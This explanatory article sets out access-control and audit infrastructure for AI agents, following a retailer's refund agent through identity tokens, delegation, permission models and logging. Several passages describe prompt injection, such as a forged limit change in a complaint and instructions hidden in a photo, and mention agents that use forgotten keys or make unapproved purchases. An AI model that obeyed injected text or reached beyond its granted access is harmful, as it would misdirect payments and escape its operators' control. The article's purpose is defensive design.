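# Governance primitives for AI agents: shared permissions, logging and boundary definitions

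## What are governance primitives for AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that chooses and carries out actions through tools. Besides writing text as a chatbot does, an agent can look up an order, send an email or pay out money. An organisation that uses one must therefore decide whom the agent acts for, what it may do, when a person must agree first, and what record remains afterwards. Governance primitives are the basic control components used to put these decisions into practice, such as an identity record, a policy check or a protected log, and they are reusable across many agents. The word "primitive" comes from computing, where it means a simple element that programmers use to build larger ones.

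Suppose an online retailer of household goods sets up an agent to handle refund requests. Months later, its finance department adds a second agent to check suppliers' invoices and schedule payments. Each is a deployment, meaning one agent doing one job in one organisation, with its tools, data and users. A single run of the refund agent is enough to show where the controls belong.

### One refund, step by step

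A customer writes to a retailer that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a £38 refund. The message goes to the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out the model's tool calls. The harness sends the model the customer's message, along with the retailer's instructions and a description of the available tools.

The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run a function, which here reads the customer's order. The harness runs the function and returns the result, which shows one kettle, delivered on Tuesday and paid for by card. The model then makes a second tool call, for a payment of £38 to the same card. Once the harness returns confirmation that the payment has gone through, the model writes a reply to the customer. Many harnesses now connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets agents find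 and use external tools and data. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how developers build these systems, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) treat this cycle of acting and observing as the backbone of the harness. They add that production harnesses limit the number of steps, the cost and the running time, because the loop could otherwise run indefinitely.

Nothing so far prevents the model from asking for £380, or for a payment to somebody else's card.

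The first control is identity. The payment system needs to verify that the request comes from the refund agent and that the agent is acting for the retailer on this customer's case. Authentication means proving who or what is making a request. An agent usually does this with an access token, a typically short-lived digital credential that states what its holder may access. Authorization is a separate control that determines whether an authenticated party may do what it asks to do. For example, a staff badge can authenticate an employee at the door without authorizing them to open the safe.

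Authorization depends on a permission model, the rules a system uses to decide whether an agent may take a given action. The retailer's rules let the refund agent read orders and issue refunds, but not access payroll. They apply an old security principle called least privilege, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its glossary entry *least privilege* as limiting access to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks".

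As well as giving the agent access to the refund tool, the retailer needs a boundary definition to specify which refunds the agent may make. This is a written, versioned and preferably machine-readable statement of what the agent may do, may not do and must ask about. It might allow refunds of up to £50 to the card used for the purchase, forbid refunds to any other account, and require a member of staff to approve larger ones.

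Before any money moves, the harness sends the proposed payment to a policy decision point, which applies the rule and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". A policy enforcement point then passes, holds or blocks the action. The £38 payment for the kettle passes. A request for £380 for an espresso machine returns "ask", so the payment waits until a person approves it. The system also keeps two kinds of records throughout the run. A trace links the steps of the run and helps developers find faults. An audit log is a protected record of who did what under which authority, and the retailer keeps it as evidence.

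Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a working system from their company, Aurite AI, and follow one of its agents through much the same sequence as it emails a summary to an outside party. The agent obtains its credential before it makes any request, and the credential expires within minutes. The model picks the email tool and writes the recipient, subject and text. A policy engine must then evaluate the action before the email can leave, and a signed entry goes into a ledger. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that the order matters because an authorisation decision made after an action has taken effect can only report the action, not control it.

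Telling the model to stay under £50 can fail because of prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that is written to make it follow someone else's instructions. A fraudster can add a line to a complaint saying that the retailer has raised its limit and that refunds now go to a new account. The model receives both the retailer's instructions and the complaint as text, and it can mistake the fraudster's line for an instruction from the retailer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious case, in which an attacker uses prompt injection to make an agent drain its user's bank account. A policy check outside the model is harder to manipulate because it can compare £380 with £50 without reading the complaint. But the check only enforces its rule, so a customer with a real order can still get a £49 refund by lying convincingly to the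 agent.

### Why ordinary access rules fit agents badly

A conventional refund program follows rules written in its code, such as paying if the warehouse scans a return within thirty days. Anyone who reads the code can list the systems it touches, and an administrator can grant access to exactly those. An AI agent comes with no such list, because the model chooses its tool calls case by case. It might make two calls for one complaint and nine for the next, where it checks the courier's tracking page, compares a photograph with the catalogue and looks up an earlier complaint. Chan and colleagues say agents differ from traditional software in that they can adapt to instructions that leave much of the task unspecified.

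As a result, least privilege becomes awkward to apply. *Minimum Cyber Security Standards* (2025), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, defines the principle by the permissions needed for "pre-approved functions". That works for a conventional program, but the retailer has approved a job for the agent, and the model works out the functions as it goes. With too little access, the agent fails on the unusual cases it was bought to handle, while too much gives anyone who hijacks a run permissions the job didn't need.

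Oswal and Cadeddu identify two further properties that upset existing controls. An agent may exist only for the length of one task, so any procedure that needs a person to register it first will become a bottleneck or go unused. Anyone who can call a model's programming interface can also create an agent, so a company has to find out how many it has. The familiar workarounds handle these properties poorly. If an agent uses an employee's account, every later log shows its actions as the employee's. A network gateway can allow or block access to the payment system but cannot control which payments the agent makes. Checks inside the agent's program are the most common solution, but they are subject to the same failures as the program, and the team under pressure to ship the agent can loosen them.

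These criticisms are fair, even though they come from a company that sells the alternative. But the claim that nobody can list an agent's actions in advance is somewhat too broad. A policy author could not have foreseen that particular email, any more than the emails a human clerk writes, but rules apply to kinds of action and their attributes, such as whether a recipient is on the list of partners or an amount is below a limit. The set of tools is also finite, because the harness offers them to the model. It is harder to list the orders and combinations in which the model will use them, or everything that can be done with a very general tool such as a web browser, which counts as one tool but can reach almost anything online.

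Oswal and Cadeddu concede that in-process checks are "simpler, faster and sufficient" when the actions are few and known beforehand, the agent stays within a single trusted environment, and no outsider will ever need convincing of what it did. A refund agent that could only read orders and issue refunds would come close to meeting these conditions, but it would fail the last one because customers who dispute refunds and card companies that investigate the disputes are outsiders.

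Even a better model would need governance primitives. Better training should reduce the number of bad requests, but it does not settle how much access a deployment ought to have. Oswal and Cadeddu distinguish alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and what people intend, from authority, which belongs to the deployment rather than the model. For example, a refund agent should not have access to payroll, even if it behaves exactly as people intend.

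### From one agent's controls to a common service

Authors do not agree on a single list of primitives. Oswal and Cadeddu have five, each of which answers a question about an agent:

- discovery: does the organisation know that it exists?
- identity: what is it, provably?
- governance: may it take this action?
- attestation: what happened, in a form that someone else can check?
- supply chain: what is it made of, and has that changed?

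The last is easy to overlook. An agent's behaviour depends on the descriptions of its tools as well as on its code, so an attacker who edits a description can change what the agent does without touching a line of the program. (Their own control system does not yet check for this, as they say openly.)

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes four primitives of a different kind. One divides the system into a part that evaluates intent and four parts that enforce its decisions on networks, identities, devices and data. The others are the ability to stop an action at any point, authority that shrinks with each delegation, and audit records structured as evidence. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a third proposal, AgentBound, which combines five components into a checkpoint that every consequential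 action must pass.

The three designs differ partly in what they count as a primitive. All of them check the model's chosen action before it takes effect and keep a record for later inspection. They differ more on interruption. Oswal and Cadeddu's policy engine only permits or denies an action, and human approval is not one of their five primitives, while Tallam extends that choice with six kinds of interruption. For the retailer, a workable set is identity, permissions, boundary definitions, enforcement, approval and logging.

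One way for a company to control its agents is to have each team build its own controls. The refund team can write a £50 limit into its agent's code, add an approval button to its own screen and keep a log in its own format. When the finance department builds an invoice agent, its developers then have to build a separate limit, button and log. Both sets of controls may be sound, but a security officer who wants to know which agents can move money has to read two programs, and has to find two off switches in an emergency.

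The alternative is shared governance infrastructure, in which governance primitives run as a common service instead of as separate controls built for each agent. Both agents take their identities from one register and send their proposed actions to one policy decision point. Held payments join one approval queue, and records go into one audit log. Each agent still has its own rules. The invoice agent's boundary definition, for example, lets it pay only suppliers on file, and only against a matching purchase order. Some rules can also apply to both agents. Zhou and colleagues describe harnesses with organisation-wide settings, such as cost ceilings and data-handling rules, that apply to every project and that no project can override.

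The economic argument is that most of the expense comes with the first agent. Oswal and Cadeddu report that a governed agent needs several times as much code as an ungoverned one, but that most of this code is reusable, so the tenth agent costs a small fraction of the first.

Shared controls also let one fault affect every agent. When Aurite's policy service is unreachable, the system refuses every action, as a security control should, so all the agents stop at once. A mistake in a shared rule likewise affects every agent that uses it, whereas with separate controls, a bad limit in the refund agent doesn't affect invoices.

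Most of the technical parts already exist. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting AI systems while they run, and found that fifteen have a commercial basis in production. This rating concerns availability and assumes a cooperative deployer and users of limited skill. The paper found no mechanism adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. A retailer that wants to control its own agents is a cooperative deployer, so the finding is encouraging for this purpose. Vendors also sell the parts as a package, as OpenAI does with its Frontier platform.

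### Where the idea came from

The components predate the idea of sharing them. In December 2023, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposed seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable. It begins with an example in which a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The model's developer could have trained it better, the company deploying it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld purchasing authority, and the airline could have insisted on human consent. Because each party could have prevented the harm, each can blame another. The white paper therefore proposes baseline duties for each party, so that at least one person or company is accountable.

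Several of the seven practices match the controls in the refund run: limits on what an agent may do, with approval required for the most serious actions; a record of its actions; a unique identifier that traces it to a responsible person; and a way to switch it off. Another practice is automatic monitoring, in which a second AI system reviews the first. Shavit and colleagues noted that an injected instruction that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor that reads it. The practices are duties for whoever builds, deploys or uses a given agent, and the paper does not yet describe a common service that performs them for many agents.

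Two 2024 papers with Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI as first author address what outsiders can know about an agent. One of them, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), examines three measures: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Monitoring can happen without logging. For example, a filter can block a harmful message as it appears and store nothing, which suits a business customer with secrets to protect but leaves an investigator with no record to read afterwards. Chan and colleagues also worry about logging too much, because once agents do much of a person's business, a full record of the agent is close to a full record of the person.

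*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an identifier made up of a unique string and a set of attributes, such as safety certificates or past incidents. Each ID belongs to a single instance of a system, roughly one chat session, because two sessions of the same product can behave quite differently if an attacker has hijacked one of them. Existing credentials don't identify individual instances. A user account only separates one user's activity from another's, and an access token for a hotel-booking service cannot show that the same agent also visited an airline. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular plane and can be used to look up its maintenance history.

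*Infrastructure for AI Agents* later grouped these pieces under the term "agent infrastructure" in 2025. Chan and colleagues define it as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that mediate and influence how agents affect their surroundings. In their road safety analogy, driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights and roundabouts affect all drivers, including badly trained ones. They say agent infrastructure has three functions.

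The first is attribution, which ties actions and other information to a particular agent, its user or another responsible party. An example is identity binding, which links an agent to a legally recognised person or company. This lets a bank that receives an odd refund find out that the retailer is responsible for the agent.

Another function is to shape agents' interactions. The example most relevant to the retailer is an oversight layer, which has a monitoring system to detect when somebody should step in and an interface that lets them do so. The £380 refund waiting for approval is a simple case. Chan and colleagues think there could be strong incentives to build such layers because they make agents more usable, but leave open whether the market will supply enough of them. They also note that people may ignore warnings that come too often.

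The remaining function is detecting and remedying harm. The clearest example is rollback, which voids an action after the fact, as banks already do with fraudulent transactions. The retailer may be able to recover a payment that went to the wrong card, but it cannot unsend a customer's home address. The authors also warn that rollback may make developers careless, since they have less reason to prevent mistakes they can count on reversing.

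Chan and colleagues intend this infrastructure to be shared in two settings. Within one organisation, agents can use it as employees use a common chat service or document store. Between organisations, the parties must adopt compatible systems, which is harder because each may already have chosen its own. Standards bodies can help with this. Oversight layers and rollbacks are useful to the first company that installs them, but an agent ID is of little use until others recognise it. The retailer can therefore give both of its agents one approval queue and one audit log without consulting anyone else. But if a supplier sends its own agent to query an unpaid invoice, that agent's identity comes from the supplier's system and has no entry in the retailer's register.

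## How does a system know which agent is acting, and for whom?

When the refund agent requests a £38 payment, the payment system must identify which agent sent the request and whose authority it is using. Many early deployments establish neither, because the quickest way to get an agent running is to give it an existing credential.

### Borrowed passwords and permanent keys

Suppose Dana, who works in customer service, lets the refund agent log in as her, and overnight it sends £380 to the wrong card. The log records the payment as Dana's, so the retailer cannot confirm her claim that the agent made it. Security engineers call the missing property non-repudiation, which means that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it later. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that people already commonly share personal and work credentials with agents, and names payments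 and health records as areas that depend on non-repudiation. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it.

An agent can also take on a person's identity without being given a password at the start. If a developer runs an agent on a laptop under an ordinary user account, the agent can reach whatever that account can, and any central list of the company's agents will probably miss it. MCP's elicitation feature also lets an agent ask the user for more information halfway through a task, such as a delivery address. If the agent asked for a password and the user supplied it, the agent could impersonate the user. NIST points out that the protocol's documentation warns against using the feature that way.

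An API key is a long string of characters that one program presents in order to use another. It doesn't identify who is presenting it, so any person or program with a copy can use it, usually for everything the interface offers. Keys tend to stay valid until somebody remembers to cancel them, and developers leave copies in configuration files and logs. Long-lived bearer tokens, which are access tokens that work for whoever presents them, share most of these faults. Agents add a further risk, because even an agent with narrow permissions can find a forgotten key while looking for a way to finish its task.

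The retailer could instead create a service account, a login meant for software, for both agents to use. That would keep Dana's name out of the log. But agents that share an account look alike in the log, according to *What a first-class agent identity actually is*, a blog post by the vendor DataRobot. An administrator also couldn't shut off one agent without shutting off the other. If a supplier payment looked suspicious, the retailer would have to stop refunds too.

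### An entry in the register

The alternative begins with a register, or registry, of every agent the company permits. For the retailer it could look like this:

| Field | Refund agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | refund-agent | invoice-agent |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Finance operations manager |
| Purpose | Assess refund requests and pay valid ones | Match invoices to purchase orders and schedule payments |
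| Status | Active | In testing |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027 | 31 January 2027 |

The identifier must not be reused after the agent is retired, or old logs will point to the wrong agent. The owner is accountable for the agent and is better recorded as a job title than a name, because people leave. The purpose gives a reviewer something to compare the agent's permissions with. For example, a reviewer would question why an invoice agent can read customers' home addresses. The status lets an administrator suspend an agent without deleting its history. The expiry date ends the agent's access unless somebody renews it, so a forgotten pilot project doesn't keep its permissions.

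These fields are a reasonable minimum, but no common standard prescribes them. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public which details an agent's identity must include, and whether they should be fixed or last only for a task. The retailer can do both by keeping the register entry for months and giving each run of the agent its own short-lived credentials and run number, much like the per-session IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024.

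A register is only useful if other systems follow it. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), one of the standards on the NCCoE's list, automates creating, updating and removing identities across systems. An administrator who suspends the refund agent in one place could use SCIM to update its records in the order and payment systems. However, SCIM cannot prove that a request comes from the refund agent or decide what the agent may do.

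### Proving identity at run time

The running software needs a way to show that it is the agent in the register. One established method is workload identity, where a workload is any running piece of software. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) sets rules for issuing cryptographic identities to workloads, and a program called SPIRE implements them. When the refund agent's harness starts, SPIRE checks facts about it, such as which machine it is running on and which program file it came from. If these match what the administrators registered, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate and renews it automatically, so developers don't have to paste a secret into a file.

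The certificate proves that the program is the one the retailer registered as its refund agent, but not that the model is behaving properly. A refund agent that has just obeyed a fraudster's instructions still presents a valid certificate, because the program hasn't changed. The certificate also doesn't show whose authority the agent is using.

OAuth deals with authority, and is the standard behind the screen where a person lets a calendar app read their email without giving the app their password. An authorization server issues an access token, which the app presents to the email service. The retailer can run its own authorization server, which checks the refund agent's certificate and issues a token for one job. An OAuth extension called Token Exchange lets a program swap one token for another, and the new token can record both whose authority is being used and which agent is using it.

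### A token for the refund agent

Many access tokens take the form of a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of named fields called claims. A simplified one for the cracked kettle could read:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
  "sub": "customer-service",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent/run-5512" },
  "aud": "https://payments.retailer.example",
  "scope": "refunds.create",
  "authorization_details": [
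    { "type": "refund", "order": "81442" }
  ],
  "iat": "10:02",
  "exp": "10:07",
  "jti": "7c1e90",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint of the agent's key" }
}
```

- `iss` is the issuer, the retailer's authorization server. Its signature covers the whole token, so anyone who changes the order number breaks the signature.
- `sub` is the subject, the party whose authority the agent is using. Here that is the customer service department. The customer would be the wrong entry, because customers can ask for refunds but have no authority to pay them.
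- `act` is the actor, which is the refund agent on this particular run.
- `aud` is the audience. The payment system accepts the token, and every other system should reject it.
- `scope` gives the kind of operation in broad terms.
- `authorization_details` narrows the scope to one order. It comes from an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which engineers wrote because broad scopes were too coarse.
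- `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry. (Real tokens count seconds from the start of 1970.)
- `jti` is a unique number for the token, which investigators can match with log entries.
- `cnf` ties the token to a cryptographic key that only this agent should hold.

The £50 limit is deliberately left out of the tokens. It belongs with the rules that the policy decision point applies to each action, where the retailer can update it without changing the tokens.

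The last field turns a bearer token into one that requires proof of possession. In the version called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the agent holds a private key that it never sends to anyone. With every request, it uses the key to sign a short statement that includes the web address it is calling and the time. The payment system checks that signature against the fingerprint in the token. A thief who copies the token from a log cannot produce the signature without the key. An attacker who takes over the agent's machine may be able to use the key, so the protection depends on how well the machine and key are secured.

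Short lifetimes also make revocation easier. If the retailer suspends the refund agent at 10:03, the authorization server stops issuing new tokens, but a payment system that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept the existing token until 10:07. The retailer could close this gap by having the payment system check each token with the issuer, but that would add a request every time, and the payment system would stop working whenever the issuer did. A four-minute gap is probably tolerable for a token that covers a single kettle, but it would be too long for one that covered every order in the shop.

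### Signing in once for many tools

The retailer runs both ends of that exchange, but its finance department has a harder case. A clerk wants an AI assistant to search supplier contracts, which the retailer keeps with an outside document service that offers an MCP server. Under MCP's standard arrangement, each employee authorizes each server separately, so new staff must click through a consent screen for every service. An employee can also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. The security team has no single place to see or change these authorizations.

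MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, stable since June 2026, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system that employees already use to log in to their work accounts. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* sets out the sequence:

1. The assistant sends the clerk's browser to the identity provider. The clerk logs in, and the assistant receives an ID token, a signed statement of who has logged in.
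2. The assistant returns the ID token to the identity provider and asks for access to the document service. The identity provider checks its policy, which covers the services that administrators have approved and the clerk's groups, role and circumstances. If the clerk doesn't qualify, the assistant gets an error and never receives a token.
3. If the clerk does qualify, the identity provider issues an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes this as a short-lived signed statement that this user, through this client, may reach this server.
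4. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to the document service's authorization server, which verifies it and issues an access token of its own.
5. The assistant uses that access token to call the document service.

Using two tokens instead of one lets the document service keep control of its own data. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the draft standard that defines the ID-JAG, allows the service to grant less than the identity provider approved, or to refuse altogether. Atlassian, for example, issues its own limited tokens after validating the company's assertion.

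The verification in step 4 has to be exact. Anthropic, whose Claude products support the extension, gives server operators nine checks to run in order. These include confirming that the assertion comes from the one issuer registered for that customer, that it was meant for this server, and that nobody has used it before. Anthropic can also issue assertions itself for companies that prefer this, though the feature is still in beta. The issuer addresses for those companies differ only in their last few characters, so a server that compared just the first part of the address would let one company's staff into another company's workspace. Anthropic-issued assertions also carry less information, because they show that the user currently belongs to the company's Claude organization but not which groups the user is in.

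An employee removed at the identity provider can keep access until their existing access token expires. Anthropic tells server operators that tokens they have already issued stay valid after a company removes a user. With the one-hour token it gives as an example, a clerk dismissed at noon could still be reading contracts at 12:55. The protocol's documentation therefore overstates the effect of removal when it says that it applies "immediately across all MCP clients".

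The extension governs connections. Once the assistant has its access token, its calls go straight to the document service, and the identity provider is not involved in deciding whether the assistant should open one contract or delete forty. The token's scope may separate reading from writing, but any finer control requires checking each action.

It also identifies people better than it identifies agents. An ID-JAG must include the user and the client application, but the `act` field, which would show the agent, is optional. Parecki and colleagues do not yet define how an identity provider should validate an agent's own token or whether the agent should appear in the result. If the finance clerk runs three agents inside one assistant, the document service may receive the same user and client identifiers for all three. The sequence also starts with a person logging in, so it suits the clerk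 much better than a refund agent that answers complaints overnight, which would rely on its own workload identity.

Large suppliers have started to adopt the extension. According to Model Context Protocol's announcement, Okta was the first identity provider to support it, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code were the first clients, and the first servers included Asana, Figma and Linear. The token format the extension relies on was still an Internet-Draft in its May 2026 revision, so it could be changed or replaced at any time.

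### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the refund agent starts a second agent to compare the customer's photograph of the kettle with the picture in the catalogue. The photo agent only needs to read the two images. If the refund agent passes on its own bearer token, as many systems do, the photo agent can also pay refunds. A fraudster could then reach the payment system by hiding instructions to the photo agent in the photograph.

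Authority should therefore shrink at each step, which engineers call attenuation. If D is the set of actions open to the customer service department, R the set it delegates to the refund agent, and P the set the refund agent passes to the photo agent, then P ⊆ R ⊆ D. The photo agent may do only what the refund agent may do, and the refund agent may do only what the department may do.

There are two main ways to enforce the rule. With Token Exchange, the refund agent sends its token to the authorization server and asks for a narrower one for the photo agent. The server can refuse any request for more access than the original token allows. It can also record the whole chain by nesting `act` fields, so that the payment log shows the photo agent acting for the refund agent acting for customer service. The other way is to use a capability token such as a macaroon. Any holder can add restrictions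 to it, but nobody can remove them. The refund agent could add "images only" without contacting the server, which is quicker, but the server would then have no record of the handover unless somebody reported it.

Both methods limit the permissions the photo agent can receive, but neither ensures that the refund agent requests only what the photo agent needs. A refund agent that requests a copy of all its own permissions still satisfies P ⊆ R, so the retailer also has to decide in advance which permissions a photo agent may ever receive.

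In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined how well current tools handle such chains. Both work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product they say applies the same principles as their proposed solution. They assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output, and ask whether the agent can still do more than somebody explicitly delegated to it. From this they derive eight requirements, including authority that traces back to a person, attenuation, tokens tied to their holder, short lifetimes, revocation and decisions made outside the model.

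Three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the eight by default. MCP's authorization rules fully met one, short-lived tokens, and partly met several others. The evidence is uneven. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model, and relied on reading the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and the specification for MCP. Their two tables also disagree about whether MCP partly provides key rotation, revocation and audit records. They acknowledge that none of the frameworks claims to be an authorization system, but the finding is still useful to a retailer, whose developers might otherwise assume that a popular framework has these controls switched on by default.

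They then scored nine existing standards and found that none covers the whole list. Their scores for five of them on four of the requirements show how the parts complement each other:

| Standard | Traces authority to a person | Narrows it at each step | Ties the token to its holder | Short lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
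| DPoP | No | No | Yes | No |
| Macaroons | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| MCP authorization | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |

The retailer could cover most of the table by combining Token Exchange with SPIFFE. But on this account, it has no standard way to combine them, so its version would probably not match the one its suppliers build.

To show that the parts fit together, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines that issues a narrower token at each handover and checks every tool call. They compared it with a default system, which they also built, that passes one broad token to every agent. Over 2,000 random scenarios in a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 under the default system and an average of 1.5 under the broker. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and resisted eleven attacks on its design. In a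 further test, as they expected, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity was able to use the victim's token.

These numbers are weak evidence of how often real attacks would succeed. The default system gives every agent a token for everything, which guarantees that a compromised agent can reach everything, and the evaluation used no live model. The more solid result is that an agent's reach under the broker depends on its task and does not grow with the company.

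The paper goes too far in claiming that the broker blocks "confused deputy" attacks, in which an attacker tricks an agent into misusing authority it legitimately has. A broker can stop such an attack only when the misuse exceeds what the token permits. It would block a refund on somebody else's order, but not a refund that a customer gets by lying about their own order, because that request matches the token in every field.

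Ordinary mistakes may matter more than missing standards for now. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, covered 7,973 live servers and found that over 40% offered tools without authentication. It also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

### What the standards bodies have yet to settle

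Most specialists want to extend the existing identity standards. Kalyanasundaram (2026), in a position paper from the software company WSO2, argues that two decades of work on delegation and shared logins make separate infrastructure for agents unnecessary, and NIST takes much the same view. Hushmesh, a company that commented on NIST's post, disagrees. It argues that an agent is only as trustworthy as the organisation that runs it, including its administrators and its handling of keys, and that today's standards give other organisations no way to verify those things. This matters little for the refund agent, since the retailer has to trust its own systems anyway, but much more when a supplier's agent presents a token that the supplier issued.

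In the NCCoE's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how an agent should prove that it may take a specific action on someone's behalf, and how to link it to the person who approved that action. They also raised the problem that an agent may combine data from several sources, each of which the user is allowed to see, into a result that the user is not allowed to see. Tokens for single systems do not solve this problem. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In its August post, NIST promised to set out principles for lasting agent identity systems, and on 27 October it published the second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy.

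The NCCoE project will start with agents inside organisations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later, but the retailer will encounter those outside agents anyway. A customer can give a shopping agent their account password and tell it to get a refund for the kettle. The retailer then sees an ordinary customer login and may have no reliable way to tell that the customer isn't there. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials that would identify such an agent and tie it to its user, but NIST says this work is still in its early phases. NIST expects customers to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is just as easy.

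## How can one permission model serve many different agents?

Once the payment system has identified the refund agent and whose authority it is acting on, it still has to determine whether to make the payment. The invoice agent and any agents added later will send different requests to different systems. Whether one permission model can cover them all depends largely on which facts its rules use.

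### Three ways to judge a £38 refund

Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles, and roles to users or agents. To judge the kettle refund, the system only has to check whether one of the refund agent's roles includes issuing refunds. This makes the rules easy to read and review. But the role that lets the agent refund £38 to the customer's card would also let it refund £3,800 to any other card. The retailer could split the role by amount, but four refund limits across three countries and two sales channels would already mean 24 roles to maintain.

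Microsoft limits what every agent can do in Entra ID, its login service for companies, by restricting which roles agents can hold. For example, nobody can make an agent a Global Administrator or a User Administrator. Microsoft describes the roles still open to agents as lower-privileged, but they include Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which control a company's email and shared documents.

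Attribute-based access control bases each decision on facts about the request. A rule could allow a refund if the amount is at most £50, the money goes back to the card that paid, and the courier delivered the order within the last 30 days. A few such rules can replace the 24 roles, since country and sales channel are just two more facts. The work shifts to supplying the facts, each of which must be correct when the system decides and must come from a source the agent can't influence. If the harness lets the model fill in "same card: yes", a fraudster who controls the model can pass that check with any card. The rule also doesn't limit the agent to the order it is handling. If a fraudster hijacks the agent while it handles the kettle order, it could refund the fraudster's five other orders too, provided each met the conditions.

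Task-scoped permission ties authority to one piece of work and ends it when the task closes. The system needs a record of which task the refund belongs to, who commissioned it, which agent has it now and which order it covers. But something must open and close a task for every complaint, and if the customer mentions halfway through that a toaster from another order is also broken, the agent has to stop and get a wider scope.

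AZOWL AgentOps, a platform from BlueTeamK, bases permissions on both roles and tasks. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes four checks the platform makes before an agent can read a protected inventory: who is calling, whether the caller's role includes the tool, whether the task covers the action, and whether the caller still holds the task. The last check relies on a lease, a time-limited claim that shows who owns the task. Agents on customers' PCs start as read-only, with no tools on their list. One agent can ask another what a report means without creating a task, but it needs permission to delegate before it can hand over work.

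Hong compared AZOWL's components with a LangGraph application configured to meet the same requirements. Over 28 runs on invented cases, the two did equally well. Neither created tasks from conversation, both rejected agents without permission to delegate, and neither sent a report when the delivery address changed after approval. AZOWL then asked for a new approval on the same task, while the LangGraph application stopped. Each system ran each case once, and every protected write went to a mock service.

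These results suggest that task scoping is workable, but not that it requires a shared platform. A platform might reduce the amount of code developers write, because the LangGraph application had to supply its own task intake and scope checks. Even this reduction is uncertain here, since the AZOWL side needed laboratory connectors for its writes. Hong did show that one registered tool provider could serve two different workflows.

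### Where the limits overlap

The three models are compatible. A system can treat each limit as a set of permitted actions and keep only the actions that appear in every set:

E = (O ∩ A ∩ U ∩ T) − D

E is the effective permission, or what the agent can do in practice. O is the most the organisation allows any agent to do, A is what this agent has been granted, U is what the user it acts for may do, and T is the scope of the task. D is the set of explicit denials, which override everything else.

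Suppose the retailer also has an Irish shop, where a clerk uses the refund agent to deal with a faulty espresso machine.

| Layer | Largest refund | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation's ceiling | €500 | Any |
| Refund agent's grant | €200 | Any |
| Clerk's own rights | €100 | Any |
| Task's scope | No separate limit | Order 90217 |

Only refunds of up to €100 on order 90217 are in all four sets. A request for €150 fails because the clerk could not have paid it either. If the fraud team has blocked the order, that denial stops the agent from paying any refund.

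The invoice agent can use the same formula with different sets. Its grant covers payments to suppliers on file, and its task covers one invoice. One model can serve many agents mainly because adding a set to an intersection can never widen the result, so each team can maintain its own set without studying the others.

Large platforms already compute parts of the formula. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* defines effective permission as the overlap between what the user may do and what the application may do. In another Microsoft example, an application with permission to read all files on behalf of a user called Tom can read only the files Tom can already open. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, Amazon's cloud service takes the overlap of a user's own policies and two kinds of organisation-wide policy, and an explicit denial in any of them overrides any permission.

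However, AWS doesn't always take the overlap. Some resources have their own policies, and within one account AWS allows an action if either the user's policy or the resource's policy allows it. An administrator could delete the refund agent's permission to read a store of customer photographs, and the agent could still read them if the store's own policy allows it. The retailer therefore has to check which rules on each platform narrow access and which add to it.

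The formula also evaluates one action at a time. Three refunds of €100 on the same order would each pass, so limiting the combined amount requires a running total that the policy decision point can read.

### When nobody is logged in

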